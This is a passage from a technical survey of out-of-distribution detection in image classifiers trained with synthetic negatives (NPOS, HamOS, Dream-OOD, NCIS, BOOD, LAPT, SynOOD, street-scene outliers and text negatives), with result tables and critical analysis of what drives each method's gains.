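With all 1,000 ImageNet classes known, the improvement is much smaller. These are the FPR95 figures from Tao and colleagues. VOS+ is their version of VOS, which differs from NPOS only in how it samples the negatives:

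| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, no training | 32.1 | 39.2 | 44.9 | 58.1 | 43.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, energy score | 29.8 | 53.2 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 47.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, nearest-neighbour score | 29.2 | 35.6 | 39.6 | 64.4 | 42.2 |
| VOS+ | 29.0 | 36.9 | 38.4 | 61.0 | 41.3 |
| NPOS | 16.6 | 43.8 | 45.3 | 46.1 | 37.9 |

Miyai and colleagues obtained 42.7% for MCM, which needs no training, so full training on ImageNet improves the result by 4.8 to 5.6 points. The whole improvement comes from iNaturalist and Texture. On SUN, NPOS is 4.6 points worse than untrained CLIP. Average AUROC rises by only 0.6 points.

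For detection alone, this is a weak result for a method trained on about 1.3 million labelled images. CoOp, also scored with MCM, reached an FPR95 of 36.8% with 16,000 images and no negatives, and GL-MCM reached 35.3% with no training. NPOS makes more sense for someone fine-tuning CLIP anyway. It classifies 79.4% of known images correctly, compared with 68.5% for CLIP without fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning is about as accurate, at 79.6%, but its FPR95 is 67.3% with softmax confidence and 42.2% with the best score that Tao and colleagues tried.

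It is unclear why the benefit shrinks from 100 classes to 1,000. Perhaps a thousand classes leave less empty space between them, so a point just outside one class is more likely to lie inside another. The NPOS rule would not exclude such points, since by default it measures distances only within a class. However, Tao and colleagues also tried measuring distances across all classes, and with 100 classes the result was slightly worse (8.0%).

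### HamOS: walking away from two classes

VOS and NPOS sample near one class at a time. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that this produces too little variety. Their method, HamOS, starts between two neighbouring classes and records points as it moves outward. It trains an ordinary classifier with an extra output that maps each image to a unit-length vector, so all features lie on a sphere.

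1. Take two neighbouring classes $u$ and $v$ and start at the point on the sphere midway between their centres.
2. Give the point a random momentum $q$ and let it glide over the sphere for a fixed number of steps. Its potential energy is

$$U(z) = -\log \frac{d_k(z, Z_u) + d_k(z, Z_v)}{2}$$

where $d_k(z, Z_u)$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest feature of class $u$. The energy falls as the point moves away from both classes, like that of a ball rolling downhill.

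3. Compare the total energy $H = U + \lVert q \rVert^2/2$ before and after the move. Accept the new position with probability $e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}}$, or with certainty if the energy has fallen.
4. Reject the position anyway if the estimated density of known features there is more than $e^\delta$ times the density at the starting point, where δ is a fixed margin.
5. Use the resulting position as a negative, then continue from there with a new momentum.

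This is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard way of drawing samples from a distribution by simulating motion. The random momentum determines most of the route because the downhill pull is comparatively weak. Two points on the sphere are at most 2 apart, so a walk that starts at an average distance of 0.5 can lower its potential energy by at most log 4 = 1.4, whereas a random momentum in 128 dimensions has a kinetic energy of about 64. Keeping negatives out of the classes therefore depends heavily on the density check in step 4.

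The starting point is also questionable for similar classes. An image midway between husky and malamute shows a dog that could be either, which counts as known under the task's definition. Li and Zhang report FPR95 improvements of 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100 over competing methods.

BootOOD, another method from 2025 for ordinary image classifiers, derives its pseudo-outliers from the class features themselves.

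### Dream-OOD: from a feature to a picture

A point in feature space is hard to inspect. Nobody can look at 512 numbers and judge whether they describe a wolf, an odd husky or nothing at all. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, therefore turn the points into pictures with Stable Diffusion, which can take a vector in place of a word. Their method, Dream-OOD, has four steps:

1. Train an image encoder so that the feature $z$ of each training image, scaled to length one, matches the text vector $T(y)$ of its class name:

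$$L = -\log \frac{e^{T(y)^\top z/t}}{\sum_{j} e^{T(y_j)^\top z/t}}, \qquad t = 0.1$$

2. Sample outlier vectors around the boundary features with the NPOS rule.
3. Rescale each vector to the length of the original word vector, put it in place of the class name in a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a husky", and generate a picture.
4. Train a classifier on the known images and the generated ones, with an energy loss like that of VOS.

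The classifier is a ResNet-34, a moderate-sized network with no text encoder. CLIP's text space is used only to connect the image features to the diffusion model. Du and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures per class, or 100,000 in total, which took about ten hours.

The more noise step 2 adds, the further the pictures stray from their class, so that a jellyfish gradually becomes something else. Du and colleagues give 0.03 as the best variance. In the 768-dimensional text space, noise with that variance would be nearly five times as long as the feature. If 0.03 is instead the standard deviation, the noise is 0.83 times as long as the feature, which fits better with pictures that still resemble their class.

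A simpler approach would skip the image encoder and add noise directly to the vector of the class name. Du and colleagues compared several such shortcuts:

| Vector given to Stable Diffusion | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name plus Gaussian noise | 45.3 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| Class name plus learned noise | 48.1 | 87.7 | 91.5 |
| Average of two class names | 43.4 | 87.1 | 90.8 |
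| Names of other classes | 49.9 | 85.9 | 87.8 |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3 | 90.2 | 92.0 |

Plain noise produced pictures that either still showed the class or were far from it. Learned noise, trained to move away from the known features, produced only pictures far from the class. A class name is a single point, so it doesn't show how far the class extends, whereas the features of many training images do. Averaging two class names mostly produced pictures of known classes, which is also relevant to the midpoints in HamOS.

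The generated images only partly explain the scores. On ImageNet-100, learned noise came within 0.6 points of Dream-OOD's AUROC even though its images were unrelated to the class. Closeness to the class may matter little when the test sets are far from the known classes.

It is also uncertain how much decoding the features into images contributes. On CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues report an FPR95 of 40.3% for Dream-OOD and 46.7% for NPOS (Dream-OOD also had a lower FPR95 than training on 300,000 real images). But Tao and colleagues had reported 40.8% for NPOS with the same kind of network and the same five test datasets, which reduces Dream-OOD's lead from 6.4 points to half a point. On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD reached 38.8% and NPOS 44.0%, but an existing score that needs no negatives had already achieved 41.2%.

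### Non-linear synthesis

Dream-OOD's image encoder and Stable Diffusion are separate models. Training brings the image features close to the class names, but nothing ensures that a vector the encoder places among the huskies will produce a husky when Stable Diffusion decodes it. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise this objection and dispense with the separate encoder. Their method, NCIS, finds a vector $e$ for each training image $x$ by asking which one best helps Stable Diffusion to reconstruct that image:

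$$\min_e\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t, t, e) \right\rVert^2$$

Here ε is the noise added to the image, $\hat{x}_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the diffusion model's prediction of the noise. The search starts from the class name's vector and takes only three steps, so $e$ stays close to that vector.

NCIS then models the shape of each class with an invertible network. Suppose, for example, that the vectors of a class have two coordinates, $(a, b)$, and lie on the curve $a = b^2$. Subtracting $b^2$ from the first coordinate moves them all onto the straight line $(0, b)$. A point at $(0.5, b)$ is then clearly an outlier, and adding $b^2$ back places it just off the original curve. A Gaussian fitted to the curve itself would treat much of the empty space inside the bend as typical of the class. NCIS learns a straightening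 transformation for each class, fits a Gaussian to the transformed data, samples from its unlikely region and reverses the transformation.

The resulting pictures stay closer to their class than Dream-OOD's. Examples include a hamster made of green clay and a leopard-print boot for the class "leopard". With the same type of classifier as Dream-OOD, the average FPR95 fell from 40.3% to 10.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 38.8% to 33.9% on ImageNet-100.

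Much of the CIFAR-100 improvement has nothing to do with outlier shapes, however. The generated pictures are much larger than CIFAR images and need shrinking. Doorenbos and colleagues changed one component at a time, using 6,400 negatives:

| Resizing | Sampling | Image vectors | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pixel | NPOS rule | Dream-OOD | 48.8 |
| Bilinear | NPOS rule | Dream-OOD | 33.5 |
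| Bilinear | Fitted Gaussian | Dream-OOD | 29.5 |
| Bilinear | Fitted Gaussian | NCIS | 20.2 |
| Bilinear | Non-linear | NCIS | 18.6 |
| Both, at random | Non-linear | NCIS | 12.8 |

Nearest-pixel resizing copies individual pixels and leaves jagged edges, whereas bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Switching between them accounts for 15.3 points of the improvement and mixing them for another 5.8, so resizing explains more than half of the total. The new image vectors contribute 9.3 points and the non-linear network 1.6.

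The classifier can use the jagged edges to tell the pictures apart without relying on what they show. Doorenbos and colleagues also conclude that these detectors rely more on low-level statistics than on meaning. Dream-OOD's results also suggest this, since its FPR95 was 1.1% on iSUN and 70.9% on Places365, although both test sets are collections of scenes.

### BOOD: pushing features across the border

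Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, object that a sparsely populated region need not be near a decision boundary, where the classifier's prediction changes from one class to another. They keep Dream-OOD's image encoder and decoding step but choose the vectors differently:

1. Move each training feature in small steps that increase the classification loss, and count the steps until the predicted class changes:

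$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.015$$

2. Keep the 5% of features that need the fewest steps.
3. Push these across the boundary and then two steps further.
4. Decode the results with Stable Diffusion and train a ResNet-34 on them.

The steps are larger than α suggests. Each one changes all 768 coordinates by 0.015, so it moves a feature of length one by 0.42. The two extra steps can therefore move it 0.83 beyond the crossing point.

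Pushing a husky feature across the boundary between husky and malamute may produce a picture of a malamute, which would be a mislabelled negative. Liao and colleagues note that too many extra steps can take a feature into another known class. The method depends on most crossings happening where neither class is well represented, which is plausible for unlike classes, such as hamster and boot, but less so for two breeds of dog.

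On CIFAR-100, BOOD reduced the average FPR95 from Dream-OOD's 40.3% to 10.7%:

| Method | House numbers | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 58.8 | 70.9 | 24.3 | 1.1 | 46.6 | 40.3 |
| NCIS | 14.4 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 10.8 |
| BOOD | 5.4 | 40.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 10.7 |

House numbers and textures account for nearly two thirds of BOOD's improvement. Liao and colleagues attribute the fall to pictures that lie close to the decision boundary, and they tested this by changing how they make the vectors:

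| Vectors decoded into negatives | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary features, not moved | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| Random features, pushed across | 44.3 | 89.8 |
| Features moved away from their class centre | 40.5 | 91.6 |
| Features with Gaussian noise | 19.0 | 95.0 |
| BOOD | 10.7 | 97.4 |

In the first row, where the negatives depict known classes, the model scores known images below unfamiliar ones almost every time. A result this extreme is still surprising, because the training data also contain real photographs of those classes as positives.

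The choice of starting features matters. Pushing randomly chosen ones across the boundary does no better than Dream-OOD. A feature deep inside its class may need many steps to cross, and by then it may be too far from any realistic image to be useful.

The push itself seems less important. Dream-OOD also adds Gaussian noise to features, yet plain noise gave 19.0% in BOOD's experiments, 21 points below Dream-OOD out of a 30-point gap between the two methods. If the noise variant used the same selected features, which is likely but not stated, the selection explains most of the fall and the push about eight points. Part of the gap may also come from differences in the experiments. Doorenbos and colleagues found that resizing alone changed the results for Dream-OOD-style negatives by 15 points, and Liao and colleagues do not test its effect.

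BOOD's 30-point improvement over Dream-OOD is specific to CIFAR-100, and its gains on larger images are smaller. With ImageNet-100 as the known data, BOOD lowered FPR95 from 38.8% to 35.4%, but on SUN it was a point worse than Dream-OOD. Negatives at the border should help most with near-OOD images, but FPR95 fell only from 57.1% to 54.4% on NINCO and from 77.3% to 75.5% on SSB-hard.

The type of classifier makes a bigger difference than the sampling rule. When Doorenbos and colleagues replaced the ResNet-34 with a ViT-B/16, the same architecture as CLIP-B/16's image encoder, NCIS improved from 34.9% to 25.8% on ImageNet-100. CLIP with the MCM score, without further training, had 24.7% on one choice of 100 ImageNet classes and 32.6% on another. The class lists differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a classifier trained on decoded outliers detects unfamiliar images better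 than CLIP does. The decoded images could also serve as negatives for CLIP itself, for instance in prompt learning, but the Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD experiments train only ordinary classifiers.

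## Negative images generated or edited from written prompts

A prompted negative is an image generated from a text prompt for something other than the known class. A prompt such as "a photo of a wolf" describes the intended content, unlike the vectors that Dream-OOD and BOOD decode, although the generator may not follow the prompt.

Some methods generate an image from a name alone, without using a training photograph. Others edit a training photograph, replacing the known object but keeping much of the setting, framing and colour. An edited husky photograph should lie closer to the other husky photographs than a newly generated picture of a sledge would, but if the edit leaves the husky in place, the negative is mislabelled.

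*FodFoM* (2024) captions each training image with BLIP-2 and turns the captions into vectors with CLIP's text encoder. It then constructs vectors outside each class's cluster and gives them to Stable Diffusion, which generates the negative images. The training images therefore influence the negative images only through their captions.

### Pictures from names alone: LAPT

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LAPT*, train prompts for CLIP without any labelled photographs. The user supplies only the names of the known classes, and the method does the rest:

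1. Collect negative labels from a large body of text, as an earlier method, NegLabel, does.
2. For every known class and every negative label, generate pictures with SDXL, an open text-to-image model, and search about 60 million web images for matches.
3. Use a web image if its CLIP similarity to the name exceeds 0.3, and a generated picture otherwise.
4. Train two prompt vectors shared by all known classes and another two shared by all negative labels.

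The loss is ordinary classification over all the names together. A picture made for "sledge" has to match "sledge" better than "husky" or any other name. Two more terms apply the same loss to mixtures. One blends a picture's features with the text vector of its own name, which reduces the harm from pictures that do not show what they should. The other blends a known picture with a negative one:

$$v = \frac{\lambda\, v_{\text{known}} + (1-\lambda)\, v_{\text{neg}}}{\lVert \lambda\, v_{\text{known}} + (1-\lambda)\, v_{\text{neg}} \rVert}$$

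where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a blend of a husky and a sledge should receive a share of 0.7 for "husky" and 0.3 for "sledge". The purpose is to cover the space between the two groups, since negative labels are usually far from the known classes. Whether wolves lie in that space is another matter, because a straight line from husky to sledge need not pass anywhere near them.

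Zhang and colleagues compare LAPT with NegLabel, which uses hand-written prompts. On the usual four test sets, LAPT reduced the average FPR95 only from 25.4% to 23.4%. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, it reduced FPR95 from 68.2% to 58.9% and raised AUROC from 76.9% to 82.6%. On the far-OOD sets, it raised AUROC by only one point.

Better wording could account for some of this. Changing the hand-written prompt can shift NegLabel's FPR95 by more than ten points, with "The nice" before the class name working better on far-OOD images and "a photo of a" on near-OOD ones. But Zhang and colleagues say their near-OOD gain is over the best hand-written prompt, so the choice between existing phrasings does not fully explain it. The gain also depends on the known images looking like ordinary ImageNet photographs. When corrupted photographs and other styles were added to the known test images, the near-OOD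 gain in AUROC shrank from 5.7 points to 2.0.

Training on generated pictures worked better than training on retrieved ones, and using both worked best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generated pictures did better because SDXL was trained on billions of images, whereas their search covered 60 million. Generated pictures matched their names more closely but varied less. A stronger generator improved detection, but adding more pictures per class eventually stopped helping.

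### Repainting a photograph: SynOOD

Prompt-driven methods can be erratic. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) criticises their dependence on the chosen prompts and instead makes outliers directly from the pixels of training photographs. SynOOD, which Li, Jiang and colleagues present in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), uses both a photograph and a prompt.

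Take a photograph of a panda. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, lists everything in it except the main object, for example "bamboo", "tourist", "leaf" and "railing". This list becomes the prompt for Stable Diffusion 2's inpainting model. Inpainting normally needs a mask that marks the area to repaint, but here the mask covers the whole picture, and the method relies on a limited amount of noise to preserve the scene:

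$$z_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\, z_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\;\epsilon$$

Here $z_{\text{in}}$ is the compressed photograph, ε is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_T$ sets how much of the photograph remains. The model then removes the noise while following the prompt. Because the prompt mentions bamboo and a railing but no panda, the bamboo and railing should fill the space where the panda was.

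One pass may leave the panda recognisable. A ResNet-50 classifier therefore computes the energy score of the result, and the method adjusts ε to make the picture look less like a known class:

$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon - r\, \nabla_\epsilon L$$

where $r$ is the step size and $L$ is a loss based on the energy. After each adjustment the inpainting model repaints the photograph, and three rounds complete the process. An exact gradient would have to pass back through every denoising step. Li and colleagues replace that part of the calculation with a constant, a shortcut they take from research on adversarial attacks.

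The direction of the steering is less clear than it should be. The printed loss is

$$L = m_{\text{out}} - \tau \log \sum_{i} e^{g_i(x)/\tau}$$

where $g_i$ are the ResNet-50's logits and $m_{\text{out}}$ is a constant. This equals the energy plus a constant, so reducing it would lower the energy and make the picture resemble a known class *more*. The written description has the panda gradually disappearing, so the formula probably contains a sign error. A related method points the same way: Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD* (unrelated to the few-shot method of that name), also steer a diffusion model with a classifier of the known classes, and they explicitly reduce the logarithm of the sum.

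The constant $m_{\text{out}}$ has no effect on the gradient, so nothing in the loss stops the image at the class boundary. The number of rounds and the step size determine how far it moves.

The edited pictures then serve to tune CLIP in two stages:

1. CLIP assigns each edited picture one of about 11,000 negative labels. With both encoders frozen, training adjusts a projection layer after the image encoder so that the pictures match their labels. Real photographs of the known classes take part as well, one for each edited picture.
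2. The text vectors of the assigned labels, about half of all the negative labels, become trainable and move towards the edited pictures. This stage uses the original image features, without the new projection layer.

The detection score is the same share $A/(A+B)$ that ID-like uses, with the negative labels in place of learned negative prompts. If the detector mistakes an image of a bamboo grove for a panda, tuning can correct this by raising the image's similarity to the negative label "bamboo".

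In Li and colleagues' examples, an hourglass against a blue background becomes a blue sky with clouds and vines, and lipsticks become flowers. A cheeseburger becomes separate ingredients, which is less clearly a negative.

As with crops and backgrounds, the negative may show another known class, such as a tourist's backpack. The steering reduces this risk somewhat, since the ResNet-50 covers all 1,000 classes and a recognisable backpack would lower the energy. But gradients from a classifier can also change an image in ways that cause the classifier to misclassify it without changing what people see. If the image still shows a panda that the ResNet-50 no longer recognises, it would be mislabelled as a negative.

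### How much the editing contributes

Li and colleagues compared their edited pictures with pictures that a text-to-image model generated from the negative labels alone. These are averages over the usual four test sets:

| Training | Pictures | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (NegLabel) | None | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| Projection layer only | From negative labels | 22.59 | 94.85 |
| Projection layer only | Edited and steered | 17.29 | 96.21 |
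| Projection layer and label vectors | From negative labels | 21.93 | 95.01 |
| Projection layer and label vectors | Edited and steered | 14.27 | 97.01 |

Images generated from names alone lowered FPR95 by 3.5 points, not much more than LAPT's 2.0-point reduction from the same baseline. Edited images lowered it by another 7.7 points under the same training. This is good evidence that how the images are made matters, and it fits the requirement that negatives lie near the known classes.

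The comparison does not show which part of the process matters, because the edited pictures start from a photograph, use a different prompt and undergo steering all at once. Testing editing without steering would show whether the ResNet-50 is necessary. The edited pictures also keep some of the original photograph, so they may simply be harder to recognise as generated.

Li and colleagues tested between 1,000 and 100,000 pictures and got the best results near 50,000, or about 50 per known class. Performance declined slightly beyond that. More pictures match more negative labels, and every matched label becomes trainable. At 75,000 pictures, training changes over 7,000 of the 11,000 labels, which Li and colleagues blame for errors on easy unfamiliar images. Capping the number of trainable labels might therefore remove the decline.

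They also report that training the two parts separately works better than training them jointly, with an FPR95 of 14.3% against 19.4%. But the joint result has the same FPR95 and AUROC as the main result for a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32. One of the two entries may be a copying error, or the comparison may mix two models, so the reported difference is weak evidence for separate training.

### Places, SUN and the near-OOD sets

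The average hides an uneven improvement. All three methods below use CLIP-B/16, and the figures are FPR95:

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.9 | 20.5 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 25.4 |
| LAPT | 1.2 | 19.1 | 33.0 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| SynOOD | 1.6 | 20.5 | 12.1 | 22.9 | 14.3 |

SynOOD's gain comes almost entirely from Places and Texture. The result on Places is strange because SUN also consists of scenes, yet its FPR95 hardly moved. Nearly all the other methods that Li and colleagues list do better on SUN than on Places. It is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, since the same thing happened with three CLIP models:

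| CLIP model | SUN, NegLabel | SUN, SynOOD | Places, NegLabel | Places, SynOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 42.6 | 16.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 22.5 | 25.1 | 34.9 | 13.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 35.6 | 12.1 |

Li and colleagues credit better boundaries for varied and complex images, but those should help on SUN too. A difference in image quality between SUN and Places is one possible explanation. The known photographs used in training are those with the largest JPEG files relative to their number of pixels, which favours busy, detailed images. Only the negatives come from a diffusion model. Training could therefore teach the projection layer to associate a certain smoothness with "unfamiliar", which would lower FPR95 on any collection that shares it. However, Texture also improved, and many of its images are finely detailed. Comparing SUN and Places images at the same size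 and compression would be a simple test.

Near-OOD detection improved much less than far-OOD detection, although the edited pictures are meant to lie at the border. Compared with NegLabel, SynOOD raised near-OOD AUROC from 75.5% to 77.6% and lowered FPR95 from 74.7% to 71.7%, while far-OOD FPR95 fell from 25.7% to 17.1%. The best conventional classifier in the comparison, trained on all of ImageNet, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 82.2%. Its lead over SynOOD is approximate, because SynOOD's near-OOD group adds ImageNet-O to the two collections that OpenOOD uses. LAPT reached an AUROC of 82.6% on those two collections, with no labelled photographs and mostly simpler pictures.

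Li and colleagues attribute the classifier's lead to its training on more than 1.2 million images, compared with 50,000 for SynOOD. The SynOOD figure leaves out the labelled photographs, normally the whole of ImageNet, needed to train the ResNet-50 that guides the editing. Some of what the ResNet-50 has learned about the known classes passes into the negatives. The method would be harder to apply where no trained classifier exists.

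SynOOD's headline improvement of 11.1 points is over NegLabel. CSP, a later word-based method, has an average FPR95 of 17.5% in the same comparison, 3.2 points worse than SynOOD. CSP does better on SUN, at 13.7%.

### Learning to spot generated pictures

If all the negatives are generated and all the known images are photographs, a model can separate them without learning anything about what they show. Doorenbos and colleagues found that the resizing method alone greatly affected a conventional classifier's results. A frozen CLIP might seem less sensitive to such differences because it was trained to match images with descriptions of their content.

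Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, show that CLIP's features can be used to tell real images from generated ones. They had a language model describe real photographs, then generated pictures from the descriptions with four recent diffusion models, so the real and generated images show much the same things. A linear classifier on the features of a frozen CLIP model separated the two sets with an AUROC of 92.1%. The AUROC was still 89.3% when the classifier used features mapped into CLIP's shared image-text space, which MCM and SynOOD use.

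The classifier responded to how polished a picture looked. Cleanly framed pictures with clean low-light areas tended to score as generated, while those with the texture of instant film or a documentary look tended to score as real. The strongest single cue had a correlation of only 0.33 with the classifier's score, while a classifier restricted to 168 named cues reached 83.4%, so removing one visible artefact would not be enough to hide which images were generated.

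The classifier also learned cues specific to its generators. Its average precision (higher is better) was 0.92 on pictures like those in its training data and 0.42 on pictures mostly from GANs, an older type of generator. Willi and colleagues found that it tended to rank these GAN pictures as more real than actual photographs. Prompted negatives usually come from one generator, so a model can easily learn the cues that mark them as synthetic, but those cues are of little use on other images.

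SynOOD trains a layer on top of frozen CLIP features, so it could also learn to tell generated pictures from photographs. But the usual test sets consist of photographs, and a detector that had learned only this would gain nothing on them. SynOOD improves greatly on these sets, so either it learned something more or some of the photographs share low-level traits with its negatives. Its main tests and ablations don't show which. A more informative test would be to score generated pictures of pandas, which the detector should accept.

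The best safeguard is to generate known-class images as well. LAPT uses the same generator for known-class and negative images, so a polished look is no longer a reliable sign of a negative. This control is imperfect because LAPT gives priority to web images that match their names well. If such images are easier to find for "husky" than for an obscure negative label, the negative set will still contain more generated images than the known-class set.

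*SIO* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2023) adds generated images of the known classes to the training data of ordinary classifiers, to give them more varied examples of those classes. On one test with CIFAR images, this raised the average AUROC of 18 detection methods from 86.3% to 89.0%. The training also works alongside methods that use outliers, so it could provide the missing control.

SynOOD generates only the negative images. A matching control would be to run photographs of known classes through the same inpainting model, but keep the object, such as a panda, and repaint its surroundings, such as bamboo. Any trace of the inpainting would then appear in both the known-class images and the negatives.

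### Synthetic outliers in street scenes

For a self-driving car, the unfamiliar thing is usually one object in an otherwise ordinary scene, such as a sofa on the road. An object detector has to draw a box around the object before the system can classify it as unfamiliar, but in ordinary training the detector learns to treat every unlabelled object as background.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, therefore paint unusual objects into street photographs and train the detector to find them. The known classes are pedestrians and six kinds of vehicle. Their method, SynOE-OD, works as follows:

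1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene. The resulting list has 90 entries, including "penguin", "sofa", "tire" and "wolf".
2. Choose a known object or an empty stretch of road, and let Stable Diffusion repaint that area with a random entry from the list.
3. Check the result with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a text names. If a penguin was supposed to replace a car, the text is "penguin . car".
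4. If Grounding DINO finds the penguin, draw a tight box around it and label it as an outlier. If it finds a car, restore the original photograph and label. If it finds nothing, discard the box.
5. Train a detector with one extra class for all the outliers.

The third step catches a common failure, in which Stable Diffusion replaces an object with another of the same class. This happened with 1,307 of 9,952 cars. Training with these labelled as outliers gave an average precision of 51.0% for cars, and restoring the originals raised it to 54.7%. In object detection, average precision also depends on how closely the predicted boxes fit. SynOOD has no comparable check by a second model that can name what the picture shows.

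The main training set contains 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 outliers. Ilyas and colleagues tested three detectors on real photographs of unfamiliar objects, after adding similarly edited images from a second street collection to the training data. The table shows average precision:

| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, text prompts without extra training | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
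| SynOE-OD, image-only detector (ResNet-50) | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
| SynOE-OD, image-only detector (Swin-L) | 57.6 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO | 55.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

Grounding DINO, the closest of these to a vision-language model like CLIP, improved with the synthetic outliers even though it could already search for objects by name. Naming the extra class "anomaly" instead of "OOD" raised the result on RoadAnomaly by 5.5 points but lowered it by 1.7 points on the LostAndFound dataset.

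VOS, which samples negatives in feature space, scored 1.4% on RoadObstacle, compared with 47.6% for SynOE-OD trained on the same street collection. The low score is weak evidence of the quality of VOS's negatives, because VOS trains a detector to assess boxes it has already drawn, and the detector found 2.9% of the unfamiliar objects in RoadObstacle. SynOE-OD found 85.2%.

The content of the outliers mattered less than their labels. Twenty of the 90 listed objects also occur in the test sets, which might have made the test too easy. Removing them lowered Grounding DINO's result on LostAndFound from 29.2% to 25.6%, but removing twenty objects that occur in none of the test sets instead lowered it to 25.1%. The loss therefore seems to come from reduced variety. A quarter of the outliers provided most of the benefit. By contrast, using the original boxes instead of the tightened ones reduced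 the ResNet-50 detector's result on RoadObstacle from 46.9% to 1.3%.

Average precision on the known classes fell by at most about two points. The drop was largest for bicycles and trailers, which are rare in the training images and became rarer when Stable Diffusion painted over some of them. Buses are also rare, but the method never replaces them, and their average precision fell by only 0.7 points.

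Here too, the detector could learn to recognise traces of inpainting, since every repainted object in the training data is an outlier. The 1,307 regenerated cars could have served as a control if Ilyas and colleagues had kept them and labelled them as cars. The results on real obstacles show that the detector does not rely only on these traces, but longer training made it worse at finding unfamiliar objects. Between the first and fourth pass through the data, the ResNet-50 detector's average precision on LostAndFound fell from 36.1% to 27.5%, while its precision on known objects rose from about 34% to 41%. It may have been learning the peculiarities of the synthetic outliers, or it may have been assigning more of the unfamiliar objects to known classes.

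## Words and sentences as negatives

Text can serve as a negative sample, so no image has to be generated. CLIP embeds text and images in the same feature space, which lets the phrase "a photo of a wolf" stand in for a photograph of a wolf. Writing the phrase takes almost no effort and avoids the risk of generating an image of the wrong animal.

Text negatives can be used in training or in scoring. In training, the text's vector replaces an outlier image's vector, and a classifier learns to give it low confidence. Scoring needs no training and compares how well each test image matches the negative text and the known class names.

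### The gap between texts and images

The replacement is only approximate. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, give typical cosine similarities of about 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatched pair, which correspond to distances of 1.18 and 1.34 between unit vectors. A wolf photograph is therefore only slightly closer to "a photo of a wolf" than to a text about something else. Image and text embeddings largely occupy separate regions, and researchers call the distance between these regions the modality gap.

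The gap does little harm in scoring. Suppose every text vector is the sum of a part $u_i$ that carries its meaning and an offset $c$ that all texts share. For an image vector $z$, the softmax share of text $i$ is then

$$\frac{e^{z\cdot(u_i+c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z\cdot(u_j+c)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{z\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z\cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

and the offset cancels, because the image is compared only with texts.

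The offset doesn't cancel in training. The known examples are images and the negatives are texts, so a flexible classifier could learn to reject texts by detecting $c$, which unfamiliar photographs don't have, and still accept every photograph of a wolf. A linear layer trained towards a flat prediction on the negatives is less able to rely on $c$, since the offset adds the same amount to a class's logit for every text. The layer can use the offset to balance the classes on average, but to flatten its predictions for "wolf" and "sledge" individually, it has to respond less to what the words mean.

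### Training on words, descriptions and captions

*On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection* (Park, Mok and colleagues, 2023) trains such a linear layer on frozen CLIP features. The known examples are labelled photographs. The outliers are text vectors, and their outlier exposure loss has a weight of 0.5. At test time the layer receives only images, and its energy score determines whether each one is accepted. The paper compares three kinds of text.

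One method generates negative words from photographs of the known classes. A text decoder based on the language model BERT turns CLIP's image features into candidate words, which for a Siamese cat include "fur", "tiger" and "feline". The method ranks the candidates by similarity to the image, keeps those from about rank 30 to 55, and removes any class names. It puts the remaining words into templates such as "a photo of a {}".

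GPT-3, a language model, generates descriptions of what each known class looks like. The method removes the class name and uses the remaining phrases, such as "short fur" and "blue eyes" for a Siamese cat, without further filtering. Park and colleagues argue that these phrases are already out-of-distribution for CLIP, because "a photo of short fur" retrieves images that look quite different from a Siamese cat.

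**Captions** come from BLIP-2, which describes photographs of the known classes. A filter then measures how close each caption $s$ is to the known images:

$$M(s) = \max_c\left[-\left(h(s)-\mu_c\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(h(s)-\mu_c\right)\right]$$

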